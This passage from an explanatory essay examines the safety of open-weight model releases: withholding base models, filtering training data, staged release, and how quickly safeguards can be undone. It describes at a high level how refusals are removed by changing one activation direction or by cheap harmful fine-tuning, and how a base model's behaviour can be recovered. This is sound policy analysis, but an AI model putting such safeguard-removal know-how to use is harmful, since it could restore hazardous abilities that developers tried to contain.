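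The main practical difference between undoing a filter and getting around the withholding of a base model is the data each requires. Morris needed only ordinary web pages to make gpt-oss-20b write like a base model, because the knowledge was already in the weights. Somebody who wants to reverse a good filter has to find or recreate what the developer removed.

O'Brien and colleagues found that even after filtering, models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A model that can search the web may find such passages, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser. The researchers point out that a person could run the same searches without a model, which limits the extra harm. Any extra risk from searching is greater for the published assistant than for the base model, which was not trained to use a browser.

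*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes another way to keep knowledge out of a release. The developer trains the model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in particular weights, then removes those weights. When the researchers fine-tuned the resulting model on the missing subject, it relearned the subject slowly. A developer could then publish both a base model and an assistant without the hazardous knowledge, and keep a complete version for trusted users.

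### What Thinking Machines and the 2026 review recommend

Thinking Machines applied much the same reasoning as OpenAI to Inkling, a newer and larger model with about a trillion parameters. The company put the full weights on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Later that month, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described the safety tests. The company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

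The company places little trust in refusals, citing research that removed them by changing a single direction in a model's internal activity. It considers data filtering promising but unproven, because a capable model might work out what the filter removed. It also says that showing a model is no more capable than its rivals isn't enough, since a release can add risk by making an existing ability easier to use. By that standard, an assistant usually deserves more caution than its base model, because post-training makes the abilities easy to use.

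For models that might be too dangerous to publish immediately, Thinking Machines recommends widening access in stages. A developer might first let a limited group use the model over the internet, then allow fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. During the earlier stages, the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. A developer that publishes the assistant's weights can't do either for the assistant, even if it withholds the base model.

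In a review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Casper and colleagues divide technical safeguards for open-weight models into five groups: choosing the training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies after release. Under staged release, they discuss methods such as keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's servers, but they don't propose withholding the base model while publishing the assistant. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their interest in filtering training data is unsurprising, but they also stress its limits.

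Casper and colleagues argue in their review that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is therefore to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, but they aren't sure that even this is possible. They point out that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### When added friction is worth something

A safeguard that can be broken can still prevent harm by delaying misuse until defenders are ready, or by requiring a skill that most would-be misusers lack. Withholding a base model could in principle do either.

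A delay helps most when attackers have nothing comparable in the meantime and defenders use the time to prepare. Thinking Machines gives the example of Anthropic, which let a small group of trusted organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model before the public so that they could prepare their defences. OpenAI published the gpt-oss assistants on the first day, so withholding the base models could delay only the harm that people could do with a base model but not with a modified assistant. Delaying that harm by two weeks, or even a year, would do little to help defenders.

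A higher skill threshold matters most for misuse that many unskilled people would engage in if it were easy, such as harassment or spam. It does little against a well-funded group, which can hire people who know how to fine-tune. It also lasts only until someone with the skill shares a recovered model, which everyone else can then download as easily as they could have downloaded the original base model.

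The delay therefore depends on the first person to upload a copy. Suppose that N people could make one, and that each independently has a probability p of making and uploading it in any given month. The chance that there is still no public copy after t months is

(1 − p)^(N·t)

If 200 people could do it and each has a 1% chance of doing it in any given month, the chance that nobody has done it is 13% after one month and under 2% after two. If only five people could do it, that chance is 95% after one month and still 55% after a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why making a task harder for the average person achieves little if a few hundred experts still find it easy.

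People who share a recovered model may mean no harm, since novelists, researchers and hobbyists all have innocent uses for a model that writes like a base model. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons and share the result. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, chose not to publish the documents their filter had removed. A good filter may therefore cause a longer delay than withholding a base model, even where both take a similar amount of computing to undo.

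Casper and colleagues note that a public model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it, although nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. Removing a recovered model from the main sharing sites could therefore make harms that depend on casual access somewhat harder to cause.

Withholding a base model would reduce misuse more if the model were well ahead of every public alternative and the matching assistant had safeguards that few people could remove. Publishing the base would then give attackers a strong model without those safeguards. gpt-oss doesn't fit this description, because its refusals are easy to train away and larger base models are freely available.

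The delay in recovering gpt-oss-120b's base model had lasted sixteen months by December 2026, but perhaps only because few people wanted a recovered base model, and anyone who did could have used another developer's base model instead.
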